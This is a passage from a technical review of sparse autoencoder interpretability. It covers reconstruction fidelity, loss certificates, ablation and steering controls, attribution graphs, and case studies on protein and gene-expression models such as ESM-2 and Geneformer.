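The rise in loss also varies by domain. Among the kinds of text compared in *Gemma Scope* (2024), it was smallest on formulaic mathematics problems and largest on multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) fine-tuned a general dictionary on web text chosen for its similarity to a small physics sample. At equal sparsity, the model predicted physics papers better with this dictionary than with one fine-tuned on unselected text, and the same was true of physics questions in a different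 format.

O'Neill and colleagues got better predictions with their medical dictionaries, but that result is an average over all tokens, and most tokens in a medical text are ordinary words and punctuation. Measuring the loss only on the tokens that answer a medical question would test more directly whether the reconstruction preserves medical knowledge.

Performance on a task can drop sharply even when loss recovered is good. *Line of Sight* (2025) reports that loss recovered in a model that handles images and text was fairly competitive with results for language-only models. Replacing the activations at image tokens with the autoencoder's reconstructions only slightly reduced accuracy on questions about pictures, but replacing them at all tokens brought accuracy close to chance. The paper suggests this may be because the autoencoder was trained mostly on image captions, which are simpler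 than the multiple-choice questions.

*Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) tested whether a structure predictor still works with reconstructed activations from one layer of the protein model ESM-2. It reports that the predictor can still predict structure, but the test covered only 17 proteins, which the researchers had filtered partly by prediction quality.

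### A certificate for the substituted model

A substitution test describes one sample of text. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derive a guarantee that extends to new text from the same source. They first run the autoencoder on separate calibration text and collect every feature that is ever among the 64 strongest at a position. These features form a pool, and a restricted substitute may use no others. The original model's expected loss R(M) then satisfies

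R(M) ≤ R(G) + ε + Δη

- R(G) is the expected loss of the restricted substitute.
- ε is the reconstruction loss gap, the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the unrestricted substitute. Because the differences are absolute, gains on some inputs can't cancel losses on others.
- η is the share of inputs that need a feature outside the pool, and Δ is the largest difference in loss that any input can produce.

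The inequality follows from two bounds. On average, the original model's loss exceeds the unrestricted substitute's by at most ε, the mean absolute difference between their losses. The restricted and unrestricted substitutes are identical unless the input needs a feature outside the pool, and then their losses differ by at most Δ. To keep Δ finite, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal average the model's probabilities with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. For Llama-3-8B, Δ is 16.97 bits.

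The three terms on the right come from a test sample of N sequences, each 32 tokens long, so the bound needs a margin for an unlucky sample. At 95% confidence, the margin is

Δ × (2√(ln 60 / 2N) + √(ln 120 / 2N))

For Llama-3-8B with 10,000 sequences, this comes to 0.75 bits, and four times as many sequences would halve it. The full bound at layer 30 is

6.21 + 0.92 + 0.05 + 0.75 ≈ 7.92 bits

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal count a certificate as informative if it is below the loss of a uniform guess. The table gives their results in bits per token, and the certificates use 10,000 sequences.

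| Model and layer | Original's loss | Restricted substitute's loss | Certificate | Stricter certificate | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 6 | 7.19 | 7.39 | 8.28 | 10.42 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B, layer 12 | 5.94 | 6.41 | 7.72 | 12.42 | 17.97 |
| Llama-3-8B, layer 30 | 5.30 | 6.21 | 7.92 | 13.74 | 16.97 |

The stricter certificate controls sampling error for every possible pool of the same size at once. A pool fixed in advance doesn't need this, and Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal include the certificate as a stress test. It first became informative at about 2,000 sequences for GPT-2 Small, 3,000 for Gemma-2B and 5,000 for Llama-3-8B. The layers and dictionaries also differ between these models, so this order is little evidence of an effect of model size.

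Beating a uniform guess is a low bar. The substitute's loss is roughly the original's plus the gap, and the bound then adds the gap again. With unlimited test data and a complete pool, Llama-3-8B could therefore pass with a gap of up to

(16.97 − 5.3) / 2 ≈ 5.8 bits per token

At layer 20, even the stricter certificate passes with 450,000 sequences, although the gap is 3.45 bits and the substitute's top prediction matches the original model's on only 36% of tokens. At layer 30, the top predictions match on 67% of tokens, but accuracy on WinoGrande, a two-choice test of common-sense reasoning, falls from 70.5% to 61.9% (guessing would score 50%). An informative certificate shows that the features keep some predictive information, but the substitute may still behave quite differently from the model.

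Layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 of Llama-3-8B fail the stricter test however large the sample. At layer 4, the substitute's loss is 15.7 bits, little better than a uniform guess. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal tracked the errors from block to block and found that errors from late layers start smaller and grow less as they pass through the rest of the network. In GPT-2 Small, the ordinary certificate hardly depends on the layer. The Llama failures may be partly due to the test's limit of 64 active features, since the dictionaries normally use 192. At layer 30, raising the limit from 32 to 128 reduced the sample needed from about 61,000 sequences to about 1,000.

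In an experiment that bears directly on rare knowledge, they removed from Llama's pool every feature that had appeared fewer than 50 times in 2.24 million tokens of calibration text. This removed more than 17,000 features, and 89% of test inputs needed at least one feature outside the reduced pool. Yet the average loss rose by only about 0.0001 bits. When a feature is unavailable, the next strongest takes its place, which may soften the effect. Still, a dictionary could lose its features for rare diseases without any visible change in average loss. The certificate rose from 7.9 to 22.9 bits, but only because it is calculated as if every input that needs a feature outside the pool suffers the worst possible damage.

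The guarantee covers only text from the same source as the test sample, in this case English web pages. A claim about medical records would need a test sample of medical records, and a pool calibrated on web text might miss many of the features needed for them.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal state that their framework concerns prediction and does not establish any feature's meaning or causal role. When they reassigned the activation values to randomly chosen features, the loss gap grew substantially, so it matters which feature carries which value. But they point out that a dictionary nobody could interpret might be just as sensitive to this change. Good reconstruction is also weak evidence about how features act together. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) compared six autoencoders at one site in Gemma 3 1B and found almost no correlation between reconstruction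 error and two measures of how badly the features' separate effects predict their combined effect.

### What the reconstruction error contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, examined what the features leave behind in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. They tried to predict each error vector from the original activation with a linear formula, which explained between 15% and 72% of its variance, depending on the autoencoder. Missing features would produce this kind of error. If a dictionary has nothing along a direction t, the error for an activation x includes

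(t · x) t

which is a linear function of x.

The rest of the error seems to differ in kind from the linear part. When Engels and colleagues trained new autoencoders on it, the reconstructions were worse and the features less interpretable than when they trained on the linear part. With the number of active features fixed, its size in the middle layers stayed about the same as dictionaries grew, so larger dictionaries may never remove it. Both parts raised the model's loss roughly in proportion to their size, so neither is harmless noise.

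An earlier study by Wes Gurnee suggested that reconstruction errors are unusually harmful, because they raised the loss more than random changes of the same length. Engels and colleagues write that this gap disappeared when later researchers instead compared the errors with the difference between two real activations. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* likewise found that the errors of ordinary autoencoders affect the output about as much as changes designed to resemble real activations.

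The chemistry experiment by Koriagin and colleagues shows that an autoencoder's reconstruction error can contain domain information. They trained a second autoencoder only on what the general one failed to reconstruct, and it found features for hydrogen chemistry and the formation of supramolecular structures. The general autoencoder's closest match to the hydrogen feature was a feature for personal relationships. Adding the new features back lowered the loss on chemistry text by 0.17, so the model's later layers use some of the information that the general autoencoder left out. The new features could still do little more than detect chemical words.

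If the reconstruction error contains signal for a domain, a list of features will understate the model's domain knowledge, and a correctly labelled feature may carry only part of it. Researchers could check this by training one probe on the reconstructions and another on the errors. If the second probe can also identify a disease, the error contains information about that disease too. This can also affect ablation results. When researchers remove a feature, they often add the error back to keep the rest of the activation intact. The model might then give the same answer by using information in the error, even if it normally relies on the removed feature.

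## Whether the model uses a given feature

A dictionary that preserves a model's predictions may contain many features that contribute little to them. Other features may matter even though they are hard to read accurately. Shi and colleagues note that a later layer can use a feature without reconstructing its value. Researchers test a feature by changing only that feature and leaving the rest of the activation alone.

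### Ablation, steering and swapping

Ablation subtracts the feature's contribution from the activation x:

x′ = x − fᵢ(x)dᵢ

Steering adds its direction, multiplied by a strength α that the researcher chooses:

x′ = x + αdᵢ

Swapping gives the feature the value it has on another input, whose activation is y:

x′ = x + (fᵢ(y) − fᵢ(x))dᵢ

All three move the activation along the same line and differ only in distance. For a small move, the output changes by roughly the distance times g · dᵢ, where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation. Suppose the output is the log-probability of a warning about a drug's side effect, and g · dᵢ is 0.3 for a feature that responds to this side effect. If the feature's value is 0.2 on a patient's question, ablating it lowers the log-probability by 0.06, so a 1% chance of a warning becomes 0.94%. Steering with a strength of 10 would raise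 the log-probability by 3, and the chance from 1% to 20%, if the approximation held over that distance. Steering could have this effect even on a question where the feature's value is zero, so that ablating it would change nothing.

A successful steering experiment therefore supports a weaker claim than a successful ablation.

| Intervention | What it supports if the output changes as predicted | What it leaves open |
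|---|---|---|
| Steering | The direction can influence the output | Whether the model relies on the feature at its normal values |
| Ablation | The output on these inputs depends on the feature (necessity) | Whether the feature could produce the output without others |
| Swapping in a value from another input | The feature is enough to shift the output in this context (sufficiency) | Whether the model could produce the same output without it |

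### Necessity and sufficiency

A feature can be necessary without being sufficient, or the reverse, depending on how it combines with others. Suppose a model warns of sepsis using two features, one for fever and one for low blood pressure. Each feature is necessary but not sufficient if the model warns only when both are active, and sufficient but not necessary if either one alone triggers the warning.

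| How the model combines the features | Remove one where both are active | Add one where neither is active |
|---|---|---|
| It requires both | The warning disappears | Nothing changes |
| Either is enough | Nothing changes | The warning appears |
| Their effects add up | The warning becomes less likely | The warning becomes more likely |

In the second case, a researcher who ablated only one feature at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) reports that the either-or arrangement typically links backup paths. The paper combines the two kinds of test, noising and denoising, to find all three arrangements.

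"Sufficient" means sufficient given everything else in the activation and the input, and the claim becomes less specific as researchers swap more at once. *Same molecule, Different Knowledge* (2026) tested five language models that predicted a protein's location better from its name than from its database accession number. Copying the whole activation from the name prompt into the accession prompt recovered 88–110% of the gap in the correct answer's log-probability. Copying one from a protein with a different location strongly lowered that log-probability, so the gain depended on which protein the activation came from. After the swap from the name prompt, the correct location ranked first in only 38–63% of cases, up from about 12%, so even full recovery of the average log-probability gap left many wrong answers. Because the swap replaced every feature at once, it can't show which of them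 carries the location.

### Misleading results and their controls

Strong steering can push an activation outside the range that later layers received in training, and the output may then change for reasons unrelated to the feature's normal role. Ablation can cause the same problem. If a feature is active in every sentence about medicine, setting it to zero in one of them produces an unnatural activation. Researchers can reduce the problem by keeping the feature within the range it takes on real inputs, and by replacing its value with an average or a value from another input instead of zero. They can also test several strengths, because an effect that appears only at extreme values is weak evidence of how the feature normally behaves.

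Backup pathways cause the opposite mistake by making a feature with a real role seem to have none. The backup may be another feature, a later part of the network, or the reconstruction error that researchers add back after the edit. Researchers can control for this by also running the sufficiency test, or by ablating the suspected backup together with the feature. If the output changes only when both are ablated, the model was using at least one of them.

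Correlation between features is less of a problem for interventions than for probes. Features for pneumonia and for chest X-rays may predict the same diagnosis because they occur together, but ablating one leaves the other's value unchanged unless their directions overlap. If the dot product of the two directions is 0.6, removing a pneumonia feature with value 2 also moves the activation by 1.2 along the X-ray direction. A researcher can check for this by removing only the part of the pneumonia direction at right angles to the X-ray direction. They can also swap feature values between inputs that differ in only one respect, such as two case histories identical except for the diagnosis.

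Finally, any large enough change to the activations can disturb a model, so researchers need to compare a feature's effect with the effects of other changes of the same length. Random directions are a weak control because later layers may respond to them less than to the directions in which real activations vary. A stricter control is to ablate other features that are active on the same input, chosen so that the total change has the same length. Measuring outputs that the feature shouldn't affect also helps. If steering the side-effect feature makes the model worse at arithmetic too, its effect on warnings may be part of a general disturbance.

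### Steering a predicted protein structure

ESMFold predicts a protein's three-dimensional structure from the activations of ESM-2. *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* describes steering ESMFold through one feature at layer 36 of the 3-billion-parameter ESM-2. The feature correlates strongly with how hydrophobic (water-repelling) a residue is. Hydrophobic residues tend to sit inside a folded protein, so steering against the feature should expose more of the protein's surface to water.

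The researchers tried this on myoglobin, the oxygen-storing protein in muscle. At a strength of −0.275, the predicted surface area rose by 31.5%, from about 8,370 to 11,009 square ångströms. The structure moved by 2.76 ångströms on average, about as far as ESMFold's predictions typically are from experimental structures. The predicted structure changed significantly even when ESMFold received the correct amino-acid sequence, so the effect didn't depend on also changing the sequence.

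The researchers also ran two controls. In the first, they steered in the opposite direction. ESM-2's predicted sequence became steadily more hydrophobic, as expected, but the surface area stayed within 3% of its original value until the highest strength, where it rose by 16%. A compact protein may have little room to shrink, but the rise also suggests that steering hard in either direction can loosen the structure, which exposes more surface regardless of what the feature represents.

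The second control involved steering four randomly chosen features. Three had no effect, and the fourth changed the surface area by about half a percent at most. The hydrophobicity feature raised it by 113–137% here, much more than 31.5%. These larger increases seem to come from folding the altered sequences, so this comparison isn't a matched control for the experiment in which the sequence stayed fixed.

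The experiment gives good evidence that this direction can influence the predicted structure. It doesn't establish that ESMFold relies on the feature when it predicts myoglobin's structure without intervention. Testing that would require ablating the feature or changing it within its usual range. The researchers acknowledge that a simple probe or a smaller protein model might have produced the same effect.

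### A task with a known algorithm

Interventions are easier to judge when researchers already know what information the model uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) used a task for which this was known in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*. GPT-2 reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had traced how it does this. Some attention heads, the components that move information between positions, detect the repeated name, and others copy the remaining one. Several other heads back up the copying heads, so Makelov and colleagues intervened on whole groups of heads instead of single ones.

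Three facts describe each sentence: the name to predict, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. The direction for each possible value, such as "the name to predict is Mary", is the average activation over sentences with that value minus the average over all sentences. These directions form a supervised dictionary, which shows what a good set of features can achieve on this task.

They first tested the reconstructions as a whole. The output was the log-probability of the correct name minus that of the repeated one, which averages about 3.3 in the unmodified model, so the correct name is typically 27 times as probable. For sufficiency, they ran a substitution test and measured how much of this difference remained. For necessity, they removed the reconstruction and kept only the average activation and the reconstruction error:

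necessity = 1 − |D_error − D_mean| / |D_orig − D_mean|

D_orig is the original difference, D_mean is the difference with only the average activation, and D_error is the difference with the error added to that average. If D_orig were 3.3, D_mean 0.3 and D_error 0.9, necessity would be 0.8, because adding the error alone would restore a fifth of the difference lost by using only the average activation.

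Autoencoders trained on sentences from the task did well on both tests, but those trained on general web text did not. Similarly, general-purpose dictionaries did worse than medical ones on medical text.

The next test changed one fact at a time. With the supervised dictionary, changing the name to predict from Mary to John means subtracting the Mary direction and adding the John direction. With an autoencoder, Makelov and colleagues removed one feature and added one taken from a sentence with the desired name. They counted an edit as accurate if GPT-2 then predicted the same next word as it did with the real activation from that sentence. They also measured how much of the reconstruction the edit replaced, because otherwise a dictionary with a separate feature for every combination of the three facts would get a perfect score by overwriting everything at once.

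The basic autoencoder with a sparsity penalty did much worse than the supervised dictionary. TopK autoencoders and a gated design, which decides separately whether a feature is active and how strongly, were competitive with the supervised dictionary. An autoencoder with random, frozen decoder directions did much worse, which suggests that training the directions helped here. However, partly frozen dictionaries sometimes matched trained ones at causally editing facts.

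The good results were clearest when an algorithm chose the features that would bring the activation closest to the target. Choosing features by how well their labels fit the names, measured by F1, was less successful. This matters for domain knowledge because researchers usually start from a label, such as a feature for a disease, and don't have the correct activation to aim for. The method also requires knowing beforehand which facts the model uses, and researchers know this for few medical or biological tasks.

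### Feature circuits and attribution graphs

Changing one feature shows that the output depends on it, but not how. A feature circuit links features in different layers, and each link measures how much the earlier feature affects the later one. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) draws these links for a single prompt in an attribution graph. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, which is related to the autoencoder but predicts the outputs of each layer's neurons instead of rebuilding an activation. Each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the predictions for that layer and all later ones.

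The strength of a link is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by a weight:

A(s → t) = a_s × w(s → t)

The links into a feature add up to the input that determines whether it fires, but only because Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed. The graph therefore shows what information moved between positions but not why the model moved it there. For example, the small model they studied completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph traces each of these letters to its word, but shows almost no influence from "National". The researchers suspect that this word affects the answer mainly through the attention patterns.

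Some of the behaviour also remains unexplained within the graph:

- When the transcoder's features replaced the neurons throughout the 18-layer model, the top prediction matched the original in about 50% of cases. The test used only tokens that the model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easiest ones.
- To study a particular prompt, the researchers add the reconstruction errors back as nodes of their own. The graph then reproduces the output exactly, but nothing in it explains where the errors come from.
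- The full graph is too large to read, so they prune it. This typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%.

To check that the graph also matches the model's mechanism, Ameisen and colleagues change features in the original model and compare the effects with the graph's predictions. They report that the two generally agree qualitatively, with some deviations.

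Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, applied this to the smallest ESM-2, which has six layers. Replacing the model's neurons with the features lowered the average F1 of probes for protein families from 0.92 to 0.82, and the rank correlation between predicted mutation effects and laboratory measurements from 0.50 to 0.41. Circuits with fewer than 1% of the features kept 79% of the original performance on protein families and 74% on mutation effects. The search normally stopped once a circuit reached 70%, so these percentages mostly reflect the stopping rule, and the small number of features is the more informative result.

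The attention outputs still came from the original ESM-2, because performance fell substantially when errors could build up through attention as well. A transcoder without cross-layer links also used the original attention outputs but reached only 0.50 on protein families, so that advantage alone doesn't explain the scores.

Tsui and colleagues also steered these circuits to design variants of seven proteins. They scored the variants with a neural network trained on laboratory data instead of testing them in new experiments, and their best variant matched or beat the alternatives for five of the proteins. The designs scored far higher than random mutations, but random mutations often damage a protein, so steering randomly chosen features of the same transcoder would be a closer control. On two proteins, including a fluorescent one, designs from the transcoder without cross-layer links scored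 higher on average. Successful steering is therefore weak evidence that a circuit describes the model faithfully.

### The circuit behind contact prediction

Two residues far apart in a protein's sequence can touch once the chain folds, and ESM-2's activations can predict such contacts. In *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*, Nainani, Reimer and colleagues (2025) looked for the features responsible for these predictions in the 650-million-parameter version. They used two proteins for which a tiny change in the input determines whether the prediction succeeds. A contact score of 1 would equal the prediction from the whole sequence. For the bacterial enzyme MetXA, with much of its sequence masked, revealing two more residues raises the score from 0.02 to 0.58. For the yeast enzyme TOP2, revealing four raises it from 0.06 to 0.86.

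The researchers ran ESM-2 on both versions of each protein and used gradients to estimate how the score would change if one feature at one position took its value from the failing run. With eight autoencoders, 4,096 features each and about 400 positions, there were roughly 13 million feature–position pairs, too many to test one by one. They then kept the pairs with the largest estimated effects and set all the others to their values from the failing run. To preserve 70% of the successful run's score, 2,401 pairs (0.022% of the total) were enough for MetXA and 1,801 (0.015%) for TOP2.

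The percentages look more impressive than they are, though, because most features are inactive at any given position. The autoencoders allow only 64 active features per position, so the circuits contain roughly 1% of the active pairs. The two inputs are also almost identical, and a feature with the same value in both runs can't enter the circuit, even if contact prediction would fail without it. The circuit therefore explains the jump between the two runs, not everything ESM-2 needs to predict the contact.

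Nainani and colleagues then looked for the smallest sufficient set of features in one layer at a time and labelled the features by hand. At layer 4, they found motif detectors, which respond to short patterns. One fires two positions before an isoleucine and switches on in MetXA when they reveal the isoleucine at position 133. Later layers had domain detectors, which respond to particular protein domains. The last column below shows how much of the features' contribution disappears when the labelled ones are ablated. That contribution is the gap between the score with only the reconstruction error intact and the 70% threshold (about 0.40 for MetXA and 0.60 for TOP2).

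| Protein and layer | Pairs needed | Pairs with a label | Score with only the error intact | Contribution lost without the labelled pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetXA, layer 4 | 30 | 10 | 0.03 | 35% |
| MetXA, layer 8 | 11 | 5 | 0.26 | 47% |
| MetXA, layer 12 | 50 | 8 | 0.16 | 38% |
| TOP2, layer 4 | 29 | 13 | 0.33 | 19% |
| TOP2, layer 12 | 18 | 5 | 0.10 | 31% |
| TOP2, layer 16 | 25 | 6 | 0.11 | 16% |

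In every layer, most of the necessary pairs have no label. At layer 8 of TOP2, the researchers couldn't analyse the features because the error, which is what the autoencoder failed to capture, scores 0.59 by itself, almost enough to reach the threshold.

The labels held up fairly well outside the two proteins. For 17 of 23 feature-domain pairs, the feature scored a random protein with the domain higher than a random one without it more than 95% of the time. But for MetXA, ablating the layer 8 detector for the enzyme's own domain removed only 9.5% of the contribution, while ablating that layer's detectors for three other kinds of domain removed 38%. Nainani and colleagues suggest that the model cross-checks related folds. Another possibility is that the labels are too narrow and these features respond to something several folds share. The ablation shows that the features matter but doesn't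 distinguish between these explanations.

To test whether motif detectors activate domain detectors, the researchers used path patching. They set a motif detector to its value from the failing run and recorded the resulting value of a domain detector. Then, in a fresh successful run, they set only the domain detector to that recorded value and measured the contact score. Any drop in the score must come from the motif detector's effect on that domain detector. In MetXA, 316 of 1,580 links accounted for about three quarters of the total effect, and 28 of those 316 joined two labelled features. In TOP2, 39 of the 244 strongest links joined two labelled features. Most domain detectors received a direct link from a motif detector, which is good evidence that the proposed pathway exists in these two cases. The pathway is only part of the computation, since 84–91% of the strong links involve at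 least one unlabelled feature.

### Concepts shared by a model's reasoning and its answer

Language models often write out their reasoning before answering, and the written steps may not match the computation that produces the answer. In a September 2026 study, *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, Wang, Wang and colleagues tested whether the two depend on the same features. They ran five open models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of science, mathematics and logic questions. Each model answered once directly and once after writing its reasoning, and the study kept the cases where both answers agreed. The researchers passed the activation at the answer position in both runs through the same autoencoder and collected the features active in both. They then subtracted these shared features from the direct run:

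Δp = P(answer) − P(answer without the shared features)

A large overlap was a poor predictor of the causal effect. Among examples with above-median overlap, measured by the similarity of the two sets of feature values, 54% also had an above-median Δp, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Finding the same concepts in both runs was therefore weak evidence that the answer depended on them.

Removing the shared features lowered the answer's probability substantially, while removing random sets of other features had almost no effect. One of these controls is weaker than it looks because it drew partly on features active only in the reasoning run, which are zero in the direct run, so subtracting them there changes nothing. Two other controls used only features from the direct run, and one of these also matched the length of the total change, which is the right control for general disturbance.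 But the features from the two runs overlapped by 33–75%, and at the upper end of that range, too few unshared features would be left to form a control group of equal size.

Removing the same number of features with the largest values had only a slightly greater effect than removing the shared ones. Features that occur in both runs may therefore matter because they are strong rather than because the model reuses them in its reasoning. Wang and colleagues view their experiment as testing what the direct answer depends on, whereas earlier work added reasoning features to see whether they could steer it. Their ablation is good evidence that the answer depends on the shared features as a group, but because it removes many features at once, it doesn't establish that any single concept is necessary. Some of the groups with large effects also included concepts that didn't appear in the written reasoning.

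## A test case in biology: gene pathways and gene regulation

Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, applied most of the steps described so far (dictionaries, labels, ablation and a comparison with laboratory experiments) to two models of gene expression. Kendiukhov concludes that the models have organized knowledge of gene pathways but almost no knowledge of which genes control which.

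### Single-cell models and what they learn from

A cell makes RNA copies of the genes it is using, and single-cell sequencing counts the copies of each gene. A single-cell foundation model is a neural network that learns from these counts in tens of millions of cells, without labels, so that researchers can later adapt it to many tasks. Most of these models are transformers that treat genes as tokens, as *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* explains.

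Geneformer's input is a list of a cell's genes, ranked by expression level after adjusting for how common each gene's RNA is in general. scGPT's input pairs each gene with its expression value. Both models learn by predicting hidden parts of their input. Kendiukhov describes Geneformer's task as next-token prediction, but *Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models* describes it as recovering masked genes. The two models' training is therefore more alike than Kendiukhov's comparison implies, so finding the same result in both is weaker evidence that it holds for other designs.

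A transcription factor is a protein that raises or lowers the activity of certain genes, called its targets. Biologists call this gene regulation. Two genes are co-expressed if their activity rises and falls together across cells. Regulation often produces co-expression, but co-expressed genes don't necessarily regulate each other. If a transcription factor T turns on genes A and B, then A and B will be co-expressed, although reducing A does nothing to B. A model trained to predict B's hidden value can use A's value without learning that T controls both. Data from undisturbed cells may not be enough to tell which gene controls the other, since "T controls A" and "A controls T" can produce the same correlation.

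Researchers can investigate this with a knockdown, which reduces the activity of one chosen gene. Sequencing then shows which other genes change in activity, including those the chosen gene regulates directly and those it affects through other genes.

### The dictionaries and their labels

Kendiukhov trained a TopK autoencoder on the residual stream at every layer of both models, with 32 active features per gene position. The Geneformer dictionaries come from K562 cells, a laboratory-grown line of leukaemia cells. The scGPT dictionaries come from immune, kidney and lung cells.

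| | Geneformer | scGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 18 | 12 |
| Dimensions per layer | 1,152 | 512 |
| Features per layer | 4,608 | 2,048 |
| Live features, all layers | 82,525 | 24,527 |
| Average explained variance | 81.7% | 90.2% |
| Live features with a label | 52.4% | 31.0% |

To label a feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes with the highest average activation and tested them for enrichment against five databases of pathways, protein interactions and regulation. One significant term was enough to assign a label, which is a lenient rule when genes in a pathway are correlated. Many labels look sensible. For example, an early Geneformer feature whose top genes include *CDK1* and *CDC20* is labeled "cell cycle".

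The study reports no results for an untrained copy of either model, so it is unknown how many of these labels depend on what the models learned. Some could come from patterns in the input. In a dividing cell, genes for cell division move up Geneformer's ranked list together, so a feature that only tracked position in the list might receive a cell-division label. *Dissecting and Steering Cell Identity in a Single-Cell Foundation Model* provides a partial comparison for another model, AIDO.Cell, with labels found for about 64% of the features and about 34% of the raw activations. The gap between Geneformer's 52.4% and scGPT's 31.0% is weak evidence about which model has learned more biology, because the dictionaries differ in size and come from different cells.

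### "82,525 concepts in 1,152 dimensions"

Kendiukhov writes that Geneformer represents at least 82,525 biological concepts in 1,152 dimensions, a compression of more than 70 to 1. But 82,525 is the total for 18 layers, and 1,152 is the number of dimensions in one. Counting both over all the layers gives

82,525 / (18 × 1,152) ≈ 3.98

Kendiukhov made each dictionary four times as large as the number of dimensions, and the ratio of live features to dimensions is just under 4 because 419 features were dead. The same calculation for scGPT gives 3.99. A larger dictionary with few dead features would have produced a higher ratio from the same model.

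Calling the features "concepts" is also too generous, because nearly half have no label and the total includes some labels more than once. Features for DNA metabolism, for example, occur at layers 5, 6 and 10.

Kendiukhov's other evidence for superposition is that 99.8% of the features match none of the 50 directions along which each layer's activations vary most. Almost any dictionary of this size would give a similar figure. The feature directions are nearly at right angles to one another, so a single direction can match only about two of them with a cosine similarity above 0.7. Fifty directions could therefore match roughly 100 of a layer's 4,608 features, leaving 98% unmatched whatever the model had learned.

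### Ablating 50 features in each model

Kendiukhov next ablated 50 well-labelled Geneformer features at layer 11, one at a time, in 200 cells each. The measure compares changes in the model's output scores at the genes that the label covers with changes at all other genes:

specificity = |average change at labelled genes| / |average change at other genes|

The median was 2.36. Thirty of the 50 features scored above 2, and six scored above 10. These results are good evidence that the features affect Geneformer's output and the effect is usually larger where the label predicts.

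It is weaker evidence for the labels themselves. Each label comes from the genes on which the feature fires most strongly, and ablation directly changes the activation only where the feature fires, so a ratio above 1 was likely from the start. A stricter comparison would use genes that are outside the labelled pathway but activate the feature just as strongly.

The highest ratios also depend on very small denominators. The top feature scored 114.5 because the average change was −0.208 at its labelled genes and +0.002 elsewhere. Increases and decreases cancel in these averages, so individual genes elsewhere may have changed by more than 0.002. A feature for the mitotic spindle, which pulls chromosomes apart in a dividing cell, scored only 7.6, but the change at its labelled genes was −2.799, more than 13 times the top feature's.

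In scGPT, the median was 0.98 and no feature scored above 2. This is probably because Kendiukhov hadn't saved the cells' expression values and gave every gene a value of 1.0, so the features may not have fired as they do on real cells. A later experiment with real values found that scGPT features strongly affect one another, but it didn't repeat the specificity test, so it is still unclear whether scGPT uses these features as their labels suggest.

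### The knockdown test

The decisive test used 100 gene knockdowns in K562 cells, with 20 cells per knockdown. Forty-eight of the knocked-down genes were transcription factors with known targets in TRRUST, a database of published regulatory relationships. Kendiukhov ran the cells through Geneformer and recorded which layer-11 features changed relative to control cells. A transcription factor passed if the top genes of a feature that changed were enriched for the factor's known targets.

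At least one feature changed in 92 of the 100 knockdowns, and on average 2.5 of the roughly 4,600 features changed. Only 3 of the 48 factors passed. K562 cells are all of one type, so the dictionary might have lacked features for many factors. Kendiukhov therefore trained new dictionaries on an equal mix of K562 and other human cells. The confidence intervals below are exact binomial intervals calculated from the study's counts.

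| Dictionary's training cells | Layer | Factors that passed, out of 48 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| K562 | 11 | 3 (6.3%) | 1.3–17.2% |
| Mixed | 0 | 0 | 0–7.4% |
| Mixed | 5 | 4 (8.3%) | 2.3–20.0% |
| Mixed | 11 | 5 (10.4%) | 3.5–22.7% |
| Mixed | 17 | 1 (2.1%) | 0.1–11.1% |

Every interval lies below 30%, the share Kendiukhov had set as the criterion for success. The few passes could even be luck. If each of the 48 factors had a 5% chance of a false match, three or more would pass 43% of the time.

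The increase from three to five is not evidence of improvement. The three factors that passed with the first dictionary all failed with the second, and five others passed. If each of these eight changes were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as uneven as five to three would occur 73% of the time. Either most of the matches are accidental, or each dictionary captures a different small part of what Geneformer has learned.

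The 92 knockdowns that changed at least one feature also need a baseline, because any two groups of cells differ somewhat, for example in how many cells are dividing. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable Features in Single-Cell Foundation Models* reports that features in three such models, including Geneformer, carry technical signals as well as biological ones. Testing groups of 20 control cells as if they were knockdowns would show how often a feature changes without a knockdown, but Kendiukhov reports no such test.

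### Whether the model is the bottleneck

Kendiukhov concludes from the second set of dictionaries that the limit lies in Geneformer's representations and not in the autoencoder or its training data. But the new dictionaries differed from the first set only in their training cells. They had the same design, size and number of active features, and Kendiukhov scored them against the same database with the same rule. The experiment therefore makes the training data a less likely explanation, but it doesn't test whether the autoencoder's design and settings, the database or the scoring rule caused the limit.

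One of these is the TRRUST database, which Kendiukhov acknowledges contains only a fraction of real regulatory relationships. Suppose that a factor controls 200 genes, that TRRUST lists 12 of them, and that a feature passes if its top 20 genes include at least two listed targets. Even a feature whose top 20 genes were all true targets, drawn at random from the 200, would pass only 34% of the time. If Geneformer had such a feature for every factor, about 16 of the 48 would pass, far more than the three observed. If it had one for a quarter of the factors, about four would pass. On these assumptions, the result is evidence that Geneformer lacks good regulatory features for most factors, but it could still have them for a substantial minority.

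A factor also can't pass unless the dictionary has a feature whose top genes match the factor's targets. Across all the factors in TRRUST, the enrichment tests found only 112 such matches at layer 11. Kendiukhov doesn't report how many of the 48 tested factors had a match, so the highest possible score is unknown.

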